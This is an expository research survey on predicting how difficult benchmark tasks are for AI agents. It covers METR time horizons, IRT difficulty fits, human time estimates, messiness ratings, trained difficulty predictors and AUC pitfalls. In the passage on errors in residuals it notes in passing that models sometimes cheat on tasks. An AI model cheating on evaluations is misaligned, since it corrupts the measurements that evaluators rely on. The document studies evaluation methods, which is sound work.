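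For example, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. Models typically reach 80% success on tasks four to six times shorter than their horizon. If the ratio is five, o3 has an 80% chance of completing a 22-minute task and, because the curve is symmetrical, a 20% chance of completing a nine-hour one. A designer who knows a model's horizon can therefore forecast its success rates on new tasks, as well as their order of difficulty, if the tasks resemble METR's.

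Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, started from the models' results instead. They fitted the two-parameter IRT model to passes and failures on METR's tasks and four other benchmarks, then compared the difficulties of METR's tasks with the human times:

log(human time) = slope × b + intercept

The straight line fitted well, with an R² of 0.81. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. Liu and colleagues wanted to predict human time from difficulty. A designer wants the reverse, but R² is the same in both directions. The fit shows that the relationship holds when difficulty comes from an IRT model, but it doesn't independently confirm METR's result, because the tasks and human times are the same.

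### Why the range of times matters

METR's tasks range in length from about one second to 30 hours, which is nearly 17 doublings. The correlation will be lower on tasks that span a narrower range, as with judges' ratings of exam questions.

Suppose difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, with the same scatter around the line everywhere. If the standard deviation of the new tasks' log times is k times that of METR's tasks, then:

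R²(new tasks) = k²R² / (k²R² + 1 − R²)

With R² = 0.8 for METR's tasks, the formula gives roughly these figures:

| Range of human times | k | R² | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second to 30 hours | 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 1 minute to 4 hours | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 15 minutes to 4 hours | 1/4 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

In the last row, human time is about as informative as a typical Angoff panel is about exam questions. The formula can be roughly checked against Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. The fastest human solve times range from under five minutes to over 24 hours, or about eight doublings, so the formula gives an expected R² of about 0.5. Liu and colleagues found an R² of 0.45 between these times and the times they inferred from models' results. They left out challenges that no model had solved, so the range they tested may have been narrower than eight doublings.

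Difficulty for models may not rise steadily with the time people need. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 models on a newer set of 228 METR tasks. Difficulty rose with human time over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A tenfold increase in human time from 3 to 30 minutes therefore raised difficulty much less than one from 30 minutes to five hours. If other tasks follow the same pattern, a designer whose drafts are all 5-to-20-minute bug fixes would learn very little about their difficulty for models by timing people on them.

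The time a task takes humans also predicts AI success less well outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite weak relationships between the two in METR's work on understanding videos and in Mertens and colleagues' 2026 study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

Even among software tasks that take humans the same time, some are consistently harder for models than others. If METR's curve gave the true chance of success and repeated runs were independent, a model would pass every run or fail every run in about 60% of the combinations of model and task. Nguyen and Fithian found 83%. Much of the variation that human time doesn't explain is therefore consistent across runs, so a rater who could see what else makes a task hard could improve on predictions from time alone.

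### Measured times and estimated times

Timing people is expensive. Kwa and colleagues value an expert's time at $143.61 an hour, based on a Google engineer's salary. At that rate, one hour on each of 200 draft tasks would cost about $29,000, while a frontier agent could attempt each task once for a few hundred dollars in total. Paying for measured times makes most sense if the designer needs people to attempt the tasks anyway, for example to prove the tasks are solvable. Otherwise the designer will have to rely on estimates.

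Time estimates can be far too low. For SWE-bench Verified, annotators sorted software problems by how long an engineer would need after a few hours of getting to know the code: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or over four hours. Kwa and colleagues timed contractors on four problems from the shortest band, which took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, and on two from the one-to-four-hour band, which took between two and three hours. Six problems are too few to measure the annotators' accuracy, but three of the four short estimates were too low for someone new to the code.

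Such errors can make a forecast of success rates badly wrong. METR counted each problem in the shortest band as taking 3.9 minutes. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's own tasks, so the curve from the o3 example would give it a 61% chance of solving one of these problems. Its horizon on SWE-bench Verified was only 0.8 minutes, which implies a chance of about 21%. Replacing 3.9 minutes with the contractors' average of 33 minutes lowers the forecast to 20%, but the same correction would make the forecast for GPT-4o much less accurate.

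The bands are more useful for ordering the problems. When Liu and colleagues inferred human times from models' results, the median rose from each band to the next, so the longer bands were harder for models. Difficulty can still overlap a good deal between neighbouring bands, and a designer cannot use the bands to rank problems within the same band.

It also matters whose time the estimate describes. METR gave some real issues from one of its own software projects to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. AI agents' success fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. One issue, which asked for simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. Three models failed it every time in about 30 runs. A designer who writes tasks about a familiar codebase should therefore estimate how long a competent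 programmer new to the code would need.

Language models can also estimate how long tasks take people. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each task's description, along with reference points for short and long tasks, and asked how many minutes an expert would need. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimates were too close together to distinguish the longer time bands well. On Cybench, the models got the general order right but consistently overestimated the times. As with exam questions, they were better at ranking items than at estimating their actual values. Even accurate time estimates would be imperfect predictors of model failures, because the time a task takes people doesn't fully match its difficulty for models.

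### Tasks that are quick for people and hard for models

For some tasks, the time a person needs does not predict difficulty for models at all. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives the example of simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics, which can be quick for people and hard for AI. Other tasks would take a person an extremely long time but a model very little.

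In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from questions that are easy for people. They identified 23 basic skills from AI mistakes that had spread on social media, then wrote new questions for each skill. In one, the model is shown a picture and has to count the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The benchmark has 544 questions, grouped into sets of four close variants.

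How long people take to answer these questions would be almost useless for ranking their difficulty, since a person can answer any of them quickly. The researchers had a good idea of which kinds of question models get wrong, but they tested each candidate rather than relying on their judgement. They ran five models on it four times each and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. They also required each question to be simple, solvable without expertise and surprising for a frontier model to get wrong.

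Since the researchers selected for failure, the benchmark can't show how common such questions are. The filter also lets through questions that models usually get right. If every model had a 5% chance of failing a question on each attempt, the question would still pass the filter 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). The five strongest of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the finished benchmark correctly on a single try. A forecaster who assumed that anything easy for people is easy for AI would usually have been right about these models, even though the questions were chosen as counterexamples.

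The assumption works less well for reliability. When the same five models had to answer consistently correctly across repeated attempts and close variants, their average score fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text, so giving models longer to think can also change which questions are hardest.

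People outside Google are now looking for more of these failures. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that frontier models still fail. However, the prizes are for finding failures, which is easier than forecasting them because contestants can discard their wrong guesses.

Puzzles that vary in difficulty for people give a better idea of how well difficulty for people predicts difficulty for models. *CREATE* (2026) used picture puzzles in which the solver has to find a shared concept. Fewer people solved the puzzles that people rated harder (rank correlation −0.76), but the ratings correlated less strongly with the number of models that solved each puzzle (−0.33). Of the 56 puzzles that people had solved, 30 (54%) were solved by at least one of 11 models, as were 9 of the 24 (38%)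 that nobody had solved.

*The Shared Word* (2026) found a similar partial overlap on Dutch word puzzles. Each puzzle had three human judgements. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized open-weight model, solved 47% of the puzzles that all three got right and 18% of those that all three got wrong. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three got wrong. The researchers inspected these puzzles and found no single cause. A ranking based on human difficulty may therefore work for one model but misplace many items for another.

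### What people's ratings add to human time

If the time a task takes people leaves out part of what makes it hard, a designer could ask people to rate the rest. METR's researchers had noticed that agents struggled in "messier" environments, where feedback is unclear or the agent has to look for information. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length asked the agent to work out a hidden function while testing as few guesses as possible.

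To measure this, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 yes-or-no features that they expected to make tasks both more realistic and harder for AI. These included coming from real life, involving a novel situation, requiring the agent to ration a limited resource, and allowing mistakes that are hard to undo. Two contractors and a researcher rated the tasks, and each task's messiness score was the number of features present. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

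They then compared the messiness scores with how far each task's success rate was above or below the rate predicted from human time. Each extra point of messiness lowered success by about 8 percentage points. The scores accounted for 25% of the variation that human time did not explain, which is a correlation of about 0.5.

This is the most encouraging result for human raters of AI difficulty, but the researchers chose the features partly because they had seen current models struggle with them, so it is not a true forecast. They also warn that the scores may work less well for models released much earlier or later. Applying the same 16 features to new tasks and new models would be a fairer test. The raters judged whether features were present, not how often models would fail, so the study does not show how well people would estimate failure rates directly, as in the Angoff method.

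### GPT-5.4 as a rater of METR's tasks

In 2026, a researcher had GPT-5.4 rate METR tasks to test whether a language model could explain why recent models do better on some tasks than on others of the same length. GPT-5.4 could explore each task much more thoroughly than the models that rated exam questions from their text, because it worked inside the task's environment with the same instructions and tools as an agent attempting the task. It could open files, run commands and read the scoring code if the task provided it. The researcher left out METR's single-step tasks, which recent models almost always solve.

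GPT-5.4 rated each task on about 25 yes-or-no features and gave a reason and a level of confidence for each. Some features concerned feedback, such as whether the agent could check its exact score cheaply and as often as it liked. Others covered the work itself:

- whether the task resembled those that AI companies probably train on
- whether known methods were enough or the agent needed a new idea
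- whether the agent might have to abandon a partly working solution and start again
- whether the work split into many short pieces

The researcher wanted to see which features predicted the residual, the part of a model's result that human time does not explain:

residual = success rate predicted from human time − actual success rate

If METR's curve predicts 60% success and the model succeeds 25% of the time, the residual is 35 percentage points. A positive residual means the task is harder for the model than the task's length implies. The researcher averaged the residuals of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

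Predicting residuals is harder than ranking the tasks. A rater who could only tell ten-minute jobs from ten-hour ones would rank METR's tasks fairly well by success rate but could not predict the residuals. Poor results on this test therefore do not show that GPT-5.4 would rank the tasks poorly.

The researcher refined the features and the prompt on a small subset of the tasks, and recorded which features looked most promising before analysing the full set. One of these was present if the agent could improve its solution in small steps by combining known methods, or if the task was so routine that the agent didn't need to. Another was present if the agent could check its progress with little effort and needed no new ideas.

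Neither these features nor the others were clearly related to the residual. The researcher measured each feature's correlation with the residual, the difference in average residual between tasks with and without it, and how well it predicted whether the residual was positive or negative. For the three most promising features, the effects were small and uncertain, and one was in the wrong direction. Among the wider set, only one feature had a significant effect in the expected direction: whether the agent could solve the task by combining methods it already knew. That effect was barely significant, and only on one measure.

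GPT-5.4 also directly rated how much harder each task was for AI than for people, from −10 (dramatically easier for AI) to 10 (dramatically harder). This rating is the closest thing in the study to an expert forecast, because it estimates almost exactly what the residual measures. However, the researcher defined the three measures for yes-or-no features and did not discuss how well the direct rating performed.

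### Why the ratings found so little

The researcher still believes that recent models are much stronger on some kinds of task than on others, and suggests several reasons why the ratings didn't show this. One is that METR's tasks may be too alike, since nearly all are software tasks that a program can score, and the differences might be clearer across a wider range of work.

The ratings may also have been poor. Some features were vaguely defined, and a yes or no is a crude way to rate something like how much originality a task needs. Seeing model solutions might have helped GPT-5.4 judge originality, but it was not given them. The researcher checked some ratings and found them reasonable, but did not always understand a task well enough to be sure. The list of features covered the most popular explanations but may have missed important ones.

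Errors in the residuals could hide a real effect as well. A model that cheats gets a score of zero, even on a task it could have solved honestly. Some tasks depend on websites that may have changed since METR timed people on them. If a human time is wrong, the predicted success rate will be wrong too. The curve might also have the wrong shape, although a different kind of residual gave similar results. Finally, difficulty may depend on many features that overlap and interact, in which case testing them one at a time would reveal little.

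The small number of tasks is another likely reason. METR's original set had 104 tasks of the kind GPT-5.4 rated. With so few tasks, a feature whose true correlation with the residual was 0.2 would be statistically significant only about half the time, and less often after correcting for testing many features. The study is therefore better evidence against a large effect from any single feature than against small effects from many features.

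This may also help explain why METR's human raters seemed to do so much better. Their correlation of about 0.5 was for the sum of 16 features, and a sum can be informative even if each feature alone is weak. METR also chose its features after watching models fail, and tested them on an older group of models. To find out whether people are better raters than GPT-5.4, researchers would need both to rate the same features, then compare each total with the same models' results. They could also use past results to weight the ratings, as Ge and colleagues do in their trained predictor.

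After reading records of the agents' attempts, the researcher guessed that models do best on tasks close to their training and on tasks where they can keep improving a solution in small steps. A designer can often tell whether a task allows this kind of steady improvement by reading the task and its scoring code. Closeness to training is harder to judge from outside, because AI companies rarely reveal which tasks they train on, and it can change with each new model.

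## Predictors trained on past benchmark results

METR's researchers gave every messiness feature the same weight, and the study with GPT-5.4 mostly tested its features one at a time. A trained predictor instead weights each feature based on past results. Researchers take tasks that many models have attempted, describe each task in numbers, and fit an equation that relates those numbers to difficulty. They can then apply the equation to a draft task that no model has attempted.

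These predictors rank new tasks moderately well when the training data include other tasks from the same benchmark, but much worse when the whole benchmark is new.

### Fitting the equation

The idea comes from research on tests for people. Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, trace it to 1973 work by the psychometrician Gerhard Fischer, who treated an item's difficulty as a weighted sum of features such as the mental operations it requires. Experts had to choose the features and code each item by hand.

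Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, developed the version that later work on AI agents builds on. They used the results of 172 language models on 217,268 questions from 22 datasets, and had a language model turn the text of each question into numbers. Ge and colleagues adapted the method to coding agents, in four steps:

1. Fit the Rasch model to past results, which gives an ability θ for each agent and a difficulty b for each task.
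2. Turn each task into a list of numbers, called its features.
3. Find the weights that best predict b from the features.
4. Compute the features of a new task and use the weights to predict its difficulty.

For the third step, Ge and colleagues use ridge regression. If fⱼ is the list of features of old task j, ridge regression chooses the intercept w₀ and the weights w that make this total as small as possible:

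Σⱼ (bⱼ − w₀ − w · fⱼ)² + λ Σₖ wₖ²

The first part is the squared error on the old tasks. The second part is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, an equation with thousands of features and only 500 tasks could fit the old tasks perfectly by coincidence and then fail on new ones. With just one feature, measured from its average, the best weight is:

w = Σⱼ fⱼbⱼ / (Σⱼ fⱼ² + λ)

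If the top of this fraction is 60 and Σⱼ fⱼ² is 100, the weight is 0.6 without a penalty and 0.5 with λ = 20. Researchers choose λ by holding back some of the old tasks and checking which value gives the best predictions for them. The penalty also pulls predictions towards the average, so a predictor can rank the tasks correctly but place the hardest and easiest too close together, as human judges often do.

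Here is a small invented example. Suppose a language model has scored each task from 1 to 5 for the complexity of its solution and for the specialist knowledge it requires, and the fitted equation is:

predicted b = −2.6 + 0.6 × complexity + 0.4 × knowledge

A draft task that scores 4 for complexity and 3 for knowledge has a predicted difficulty of −2.6 + 2.4 + 1.2 = 1.0. Under the Rasch model, an agent with ability θ = 1.5 has a 62% chance of solving it, and an agent with θ = 0 has a 27% chance. The abilities are estimated from results on the old tasks, so the designer can forecast success rates only for agents that have such results, or for new pairings of a model and a scaffold that each have them.

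The forecast depends on a great many attempts at other tasks, although no model attempts the draft task itself. Krsteski and Meyer (2026) assembled 415,470 agent results for *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*. A designer can often get such results free from public leaderboards.

### Turning a task into numbers

A forecast's quality depends heavily on the features the predictor uses. Truong and colleagues represented each question by its embedding from Llama 3 8B, a list of 4,096 numbers that the model computes as it processes the text. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. Ge and colleagues gave an open-weight model each task, its reference solution and a question about how hard the task would be for a coding agent. They recorded the model's internal numbers at the end of the prompt instead of using its answer. With such features, nobody has to decide in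 advance what makes a task hard, but the fitted weights are almost impossible to interpret.

Rubric scores are easier to interpret. In *Language Task Difficulty Prediction Through LLM-Annotated Meta-Features* (2024), Moros-Daval, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo had GPT-4 score questions on 11 features, including negation, vocabulary and the amount of reasoning required. They trained a random forest (a set of decision trees) on these scores to predict the share of models that got each question wrong. On subjects from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, the features explained 68% to 83% of the variation in difficulty (an R² of 0.68 to 0.83). On questions from the US law school admission test, R² was −0.07, slightly worse than guessing the average difficulty every time.

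Ge and colleagues wrote a rubric for coding tasks and had Claude Opus 4.6 apply it. A task scores 1 for solution complexity if the fix is trivial, such as changing a value, and 5 if it needs architectural changes or involves subtle edge cases. Other features include how unusual the task is, how precisely it describes the bug, and how hard it is to check a solution. GPT-5.4 also explored each task's code, without trying to solve the task, and rated features such as how widely the necessary changes would be spread. The predictor used 15 features in all. Its regression learned from the agents' results how these features add up to difficulty, whereas an LLM rater has to judge this itself.

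Krsteski and Meyer added a feature based on how uncertain a small model is about the next piece of text. At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability p(v) to every possible next token v, a word or part of a word. The entropy of these probabilities is:

H = −Σᵥ p(v) ln p(v)

The entropy, H, is 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely, but only 0.06 if one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%. Krsteski and Meyer had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning about each task, then measured the entropy of Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open-weight model, throughout that text. They summarised its average, its spread, and how it rose and fell. This might work partly because, as Truong and colleagues suggested but did not test, questions may be hard for models whose training data contained little similar text. Nobody grades Claude's reasoning, but for a maths problem, writing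 it may come close to attempting the task.

A designer can also count features of a task, such as the files in a software project or the lines that the correct solution changes. Counting takes little computation and gives the same result every time. It also requires no language model, so a secret task can stay on the designer's computer. Ge and colleagues, by contrast, had to send Claude the tasks with their solutions and tests to get rubric scores.

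### New tasks for coding agents

Ge and colleagues tested their predictor on four benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO. SWE-bench Pro resembles SWE-bench Verified in format, but its software problems are harder and more varied. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of tasks done in a computer's command line. In GSO, agents have to speed up a program to at least 95% of the speed of an expert's version.

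In the first test, the predictor was trained on a random four fifths of a benchmark's tasks and tested on the rest, and this was repeated until every task had been tested. In the second, it was trained on three benchmarks and tested on a fourth. The table gives the AUC for each test. The baseline uses only each agent's average success rate in the first test and each model's in the second. The last column comes from an IRT model that was given all the results, including the ones to be predicted, so it shows the best this kind of model could do.

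| Test | Baseline | Predictor | All results known |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| New tasks, SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| New tasks, GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| New tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |
| Unseen benchmark, SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| Unseen benchmark, GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

For new tasks, these predictors combined rubric scores with embeddings. For unseen benchmarks, the table shows rubric scores alone, which did best there.

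On SWE-bench Verified, the predictor closed a little over half of the gap between the baseline and full knowledge of the results, and on the unseen SWE-bench Pro it closed just over a third. The SWE-bench Pro test was not completely blind, because Ge and colleagues had picked the 15 features partly for being useful on all four benchmarks. SWE-bench Pro also consists of coding tasks, so the test gives little evidence about moving from coding to, say, web browsing.

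Ge and colleagues also measured what each source of information adds. They started with rubric scores based on the problem statement, then added the state of the code repository, the tests that check a solution, and the reference solution.

| Benchmark | Statement only | + repository | + tests | + solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.786 | 0.797 | 0.833 | 0.845 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.718 | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.750 |
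| GSO | 0.710 | 0.713 | 0.728 | 0.774 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.789 | 0.796 | 0.797 | 0.799 |

On GSO, the problem statement alone did not improve predictions over the baseline of 0.718 for new tasks. The statement names a function to speed up but gives little idea of how hard that will be. Adding the reference solution improved predictions the most. On SWE-bench Verified, the tests helped more than the solution, though the two contain overlapping information. When Ge and colleagues removed only the tests from the full set of inputs, the AUC fell by 0.008.

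On Terminal-Bench, adding information beyond the task statement didn't improve predictions much. The prompt included the benchmark's own label of "easy", "medium" or "hard" from the start, so a human judgement may already have supplied some of the information about difficulty.

Benchmark designers usually have this information before they run any model, because they need tests to grade solutions and a reference solution to prove that a task is possible. They can therefore forecast difficulty better than an outsider who sees only the task description.

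### Why AUC can flatter a predictor

The baseline on SWE-bench Verified uses no information about individual tasks, yet its AUC is 0.718, well above the 0.5 of random guessing. AUC compares every success with every failure, even when they come from different agents. Strong agents produce more of the successes and weak agents more of the failures, so a forecast can rank many of these pairs correctly just by giving strong agents higher chances of success.

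Krsteski and Meyer show this with a short derivation. Take a success by agent A on task s and a failure by agent B on task t. The forecast gets this comparison right if:

θ(A) − b(s) > θ(B) − b(t)

where b(s) and b(t) are the predicted difficulties. If the predictor gives every task the same difficulty, the two values of b cancel and only θ(A) > θ(B) remains. The AUC then measures how often the successful agent was the more able one.

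This example has two agents and two tasks. The strong agent has θ = 2 and solves both tasks. The weak agent has θ = 0 and solves only the easy one. The first predictor gives the easy task a difficulty b of 0 and the hard task 1. The second gives both tasks 0.5, and the third reverses the first predictor's values. The table shows θ − b for each attempt.

| Attempt | Result | Right order | Same difficulty | Wrong order |
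|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent, easy task | Success | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Strong agent, hard task | Success | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Weak agent, easy task | Success | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Weak agent, hard task | Failure | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| **AUC** | | **1.00** | **0.83** | **0.67** |

AUC here compares each of the three successes with the one failure. The first predictor gets all three comparisons right. The second gets two right and ties on the third, which counts as half, so its AUC is 2.5/3. The third gets two right, which beats random guessing, even though it ranks the tasks in exactly the wrong order.

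The effect is just as clear in real data. On Krsteski and Meyer's results from 17 benchmarks, the fitted difficulties had an AUC of 0.937. Giving every task the same difficulty still produced 0.715, and shuffling the difficulties produced 0.610. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark produced 0.806, although this cannot rank tasks within a benchmark.

Ge and colleagues' predictor beat a baseline that had the same information about the agents, so it learned something about the tasks. But AUC makes it hard to say how much, especially when the benchmark is unseen. On SWE-bench Pro, the predictor's AUC fell from 0.763 to 0.696 when the training data no longer included that benchmark. The baseline's fell further, from 0.656 to 0.571, because success rates on other benchmarks are a poorer guide to which agents do well on this one. Some of the predictor's decline may therefore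 come from worse information about the agents rather than worse predictions of difficulty.

A monitor that predicts whether a running agent will fail can have a high AUC only because it recognises hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that solved one task in nine out of ten attempts and another in only one out of ten. A forecast that gives each attempt its task's failure rate has an AUC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts, but it cannot tell which attempt at a given task will fail. Benchmark designers have the opposite problem, because they want to recognise hard tasks and can be misled by information about agents.

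Researchers can avoid this problem by calculating the AUC separately for each agent, so that every comparison is between tasks, or by using the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty.

### Scattered fixes and large repositories

In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) studied a single agent, so differences between agents could not raise their AUC. The agent, the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands scaffold, had attempted 45,769 software tasks an average of 4.8 times each. It solved 49.8% of the tasks on every attempt and 32.5% on none.

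Al-Haque and Johnson described each task with 54 features that a program can calculate: 13 from the reference patch (the code changes that solve the task), 14 from the repository and 27 from the wording of the prompt. They trained ensembles of decision trees on 80% of the tasks and tested them on the rest. Predictions of whether the agent would solve a task at least once had an AUC of 0.863. Predictions of the pass rate had an R² of 0.41, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.64.

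| Features | AUC |
|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.599 |
| Repository only | 0.839 |
| Patch only | 0.846 |
| Patch and repository | 0.861 |
| All | 0.863 |

The three most important features were the number of lines the patch deletes, the number of separate blocks of code it changes, and the average distance between those blocks. The more lines the agent had to delete and the more scattered the changes, the more likely it was to fail. Repository features came next, led by the number of top-level folders. One of the tasks with the worst forecasts had only a moderately large patch, but its repository had many top-level folders.

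The prompt's wording had little influence on the forecasts overall, but it mattered more for tasks of medium difficulty. At least one prompt feature was among the five largest influences for 70% of these tasks, compared with 7% of the hardest. These features measure grammar, such as pronouns per sentence, and a language model that reads the prompt for meaning might extract more useful information from it.

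The apparent importance of repository size is uncertain. The tasks came from 1,553 repositories, an average of 29 each, and Al-Haque and Johnson split them at random, so most test tasks had neighbours from the same repository in the training data. Fourteen numbers describing a repository's size and layout are nearly enough to identify it, so the trees could have learned which repositories the agent struggled with, whatever the reason, rather than that size makes tasks hard. Testing on repositories left out of the training data would distinguish these explanations. This is less of a concern for the patch features, because they differ between tasks in the same repository.

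The results also come from only one agent. Al-Haque and Johnson point out that the effect of repository size may depend on how this agent searches for files, and that an agent better at finding the right file might be less affected by size.

### Features that change difficulty

A feature can predict difficulty without causing it. A designer who wants to make a task harder, rather than just sort drafts by predicted difficulty, needs to know which features cause difficulty.

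Cui and colleagues estimated the difficulty of questions in three datasets from the results of thousands of language models. They then showed Gemini 3.1 Pro sets of hard and easy questions and asked it to explain the difference. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, multi-step questions in which each result feeds into the next calculation were about 1.5 logits harder than the others. Questions where the solver had to derive a rate, ratio or percentage were about 2 logits harder than the rest.

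They then edited questions to fit or contradict an explanation, changing as little else as possible. These edits could move the measured difficulty in the expected direction, so a designer could use such features to adjust the difficulty of a draft question. However, one of the explanations was a defect, a faulty reference answer. Questions with this defect had the largest gap, 3.7 logits, but made up only about 1% of the test questions.

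Truong and colleagues also trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty, rewarding it when the predictor's estimate for a new question was close to the request. After training, the estimate and the request differed by an average of 0.15 on requests the model had not trained on. Because this figure relies on the predictor's estimate, it does not show that the questions were that hard for models. The researchers did run 35 models on some of the new questions, and used the results to check that the new questions gave similar estimates of the models' abilities to the original ones.

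### From known benchmarks to unseen ones

Krsteski and Meyer ran the broadest test of whether these predictions carry over to new benchmarks. They used results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, covering software, maths, web browsing, cybersecurity, office work and other areas. They predicted each task's difficulty relative to the other tasks in its benchmark, because knowing which benchmarks are harder can inflate a correlation. Assigning every task its benchmark's average difficulty gave a rank correlation of 0.519 with the unadjusted difficulties.

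They tested each set of features in two ways: on new tasks from benchmarks that were also in the training data, and on benchmarks they had left out entirely. The main results, from ridge regression, were these rank correlations:

| Features | Known benchmarks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task's text | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embeddings | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy from one small model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
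| All features | 0.399 | 0.225 |

The figures are somewhat higher in an appendix that compares regression methods on a different split of the data. Ridge regression with all features reached 0.454 on known benchmarks and 0.277 on unseen ones. It put 68% of task pairs in the right order on known benchmarks and 60% on unseen ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

The figure for unseen benchmarks is also an average of very different results. In the appendix, the correlations had a standard deviation of 0.26 across benchmarks, almost as large as their average. On some benchmarks, the predicted order was probably no better than random, and the designer of a new benchmark could not tell in advance whether theirs would be one of them.

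Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, found a similar drop for ordinary questions. They used the same collection of results as Truong and colleagues, who had tested their predictor on new questions from familiar datasets. Shang and colleagues instead trained an embedding-based predictor on one type of question and tested it on another, using 11 types in all. They calculated AUC in two ways. The first measures how well the predictor identifies which models will get a given question right, and some of this ability carried over to new types. The second measures how well it identifies which questions a given model will get right, which a designer needs to rank tasks. On new types of question, this second AUC was much closer to 0.5. They report the 90th percentile across models, so the result for most models was lower still.

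Some features carry over to unseen benchmarks better than others. Krsteski and Meyer's embeddings lost almost all their predictive value there, while entropy, which was already the better predictor, kept most of its value. On both of Ge and colleagues' unseen benchmarks, rubric scores did better alone than with embeddings added, although the combination had been slightly better on new tasks from three of the four known benchmarks. This is probably because embeddings mostly capture topic and wording. Knowing that tasks about a particular piece of software are usually hard may help within one benchmark, but it doesn't help on a benchmark about something else. A rubric question about the complexity of the solution has a similar meaning on both.

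Rubrics still need adapting to different kinds of benchmark. Ge and colleagues had to reword the scales for 7 of the 12 features that Claude scored, because the original wording was about fixing bugs. A score of 1 for specialist knowledge means that a Terminal-Bench task requires basic shell commands, or that a GSO task requires basic ways to speed up Python. The designer of a new kind of benchmark would have to write new scales, and the old weights might not suit them.

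More flexible methods can do worse on unseen benchmarks. In Krsteski and Meyer's appendix, random forests were the best method on known benchmarks (0.475) and the worst on unseen ones (0.130). Plain linear regression did best on unseen benchmarks (0.295). Adding entropy measurements from more small models improved predictions on known benchmarks but not consistently on unseen ones. Krsteski and Meyer suggest that the extra measurements pick up phrasing and formatting peculiar to each benchmark.

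Their target was relative difficulty, so even a perfect score in this test would not show whether a new benchmark was too easy or too hard overall. Ge and colleagues' predictor does estimate difficulty on a common scale, but they judged it by AUC, which depends only on the order of the predictions and so can't show whether they were too high or too low overall.

The cost saving is also smaller than it first appears. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that producing their features for 100 tasks takes 25 times fewer tokens than ten agent runs on each task. By their figures, one run per task would use only two and a half times as many tokens as the forecast, though small, cheap models process many of the forecast's tokens. When pass rates vary widely, one attempt per task by a randomly chosen agent would give a correlation of about 0.60, according to the small-sample formula for pretests. This is well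 above the predictor's correlation even on known benchmarks.

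## Models are not a fixed population of test-takers

A difficulty estimate from one group of test-takers is only useful if it holds for the next group. This works for the NCLEX nursing exam because each year's candidates have similar training. AI models change faster, and many share training data, methods or an earlier model they were built from. A benchmark designer can therefore measure the difficulty of draft tasks precisely for today's models and still be wrong about next year's. The few direct tests suggest that old difficulty estimates remain useful for somewhat newer models, but not that every item keeps its difficulty rank.

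### When stronger models reverse the order

In psychometrics, a test has measurement invariance if its items measure the same thing in the same way in different groups. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI models tests written for people, points out that comparing two populations is valid only if the test has this property. The same requirement applies to comparing older and newer models.

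Under the Rasch model, a designer could try items on weak models and still rank them correctly for strong ones. When items differ in discrimination, stronger models can reverse the order. Suppose item A has a = 0.5 and b = 0, and item B has a = 2 and b = 0.5:

| Model's ability (θ) | Pass rate on A | Pass rate on B |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 38% | 5% |
| 0.67 | 58% | 58% |
| 2 | 73% | 95% |

B is much harder than A for the weakest model but easier for the strongest. The order reverses at the ability where the two pass rates are equal:

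θ = (a(A)b(A) − a(B)b(B)) / (a(A) − a(B)) = (0 − 1) / (0.5 − 2) = 0.67

A designer who tested both items only on models below this level would get the order wrong for every model above it. More attempts on the same models would only increase the designer's confidence in that order.

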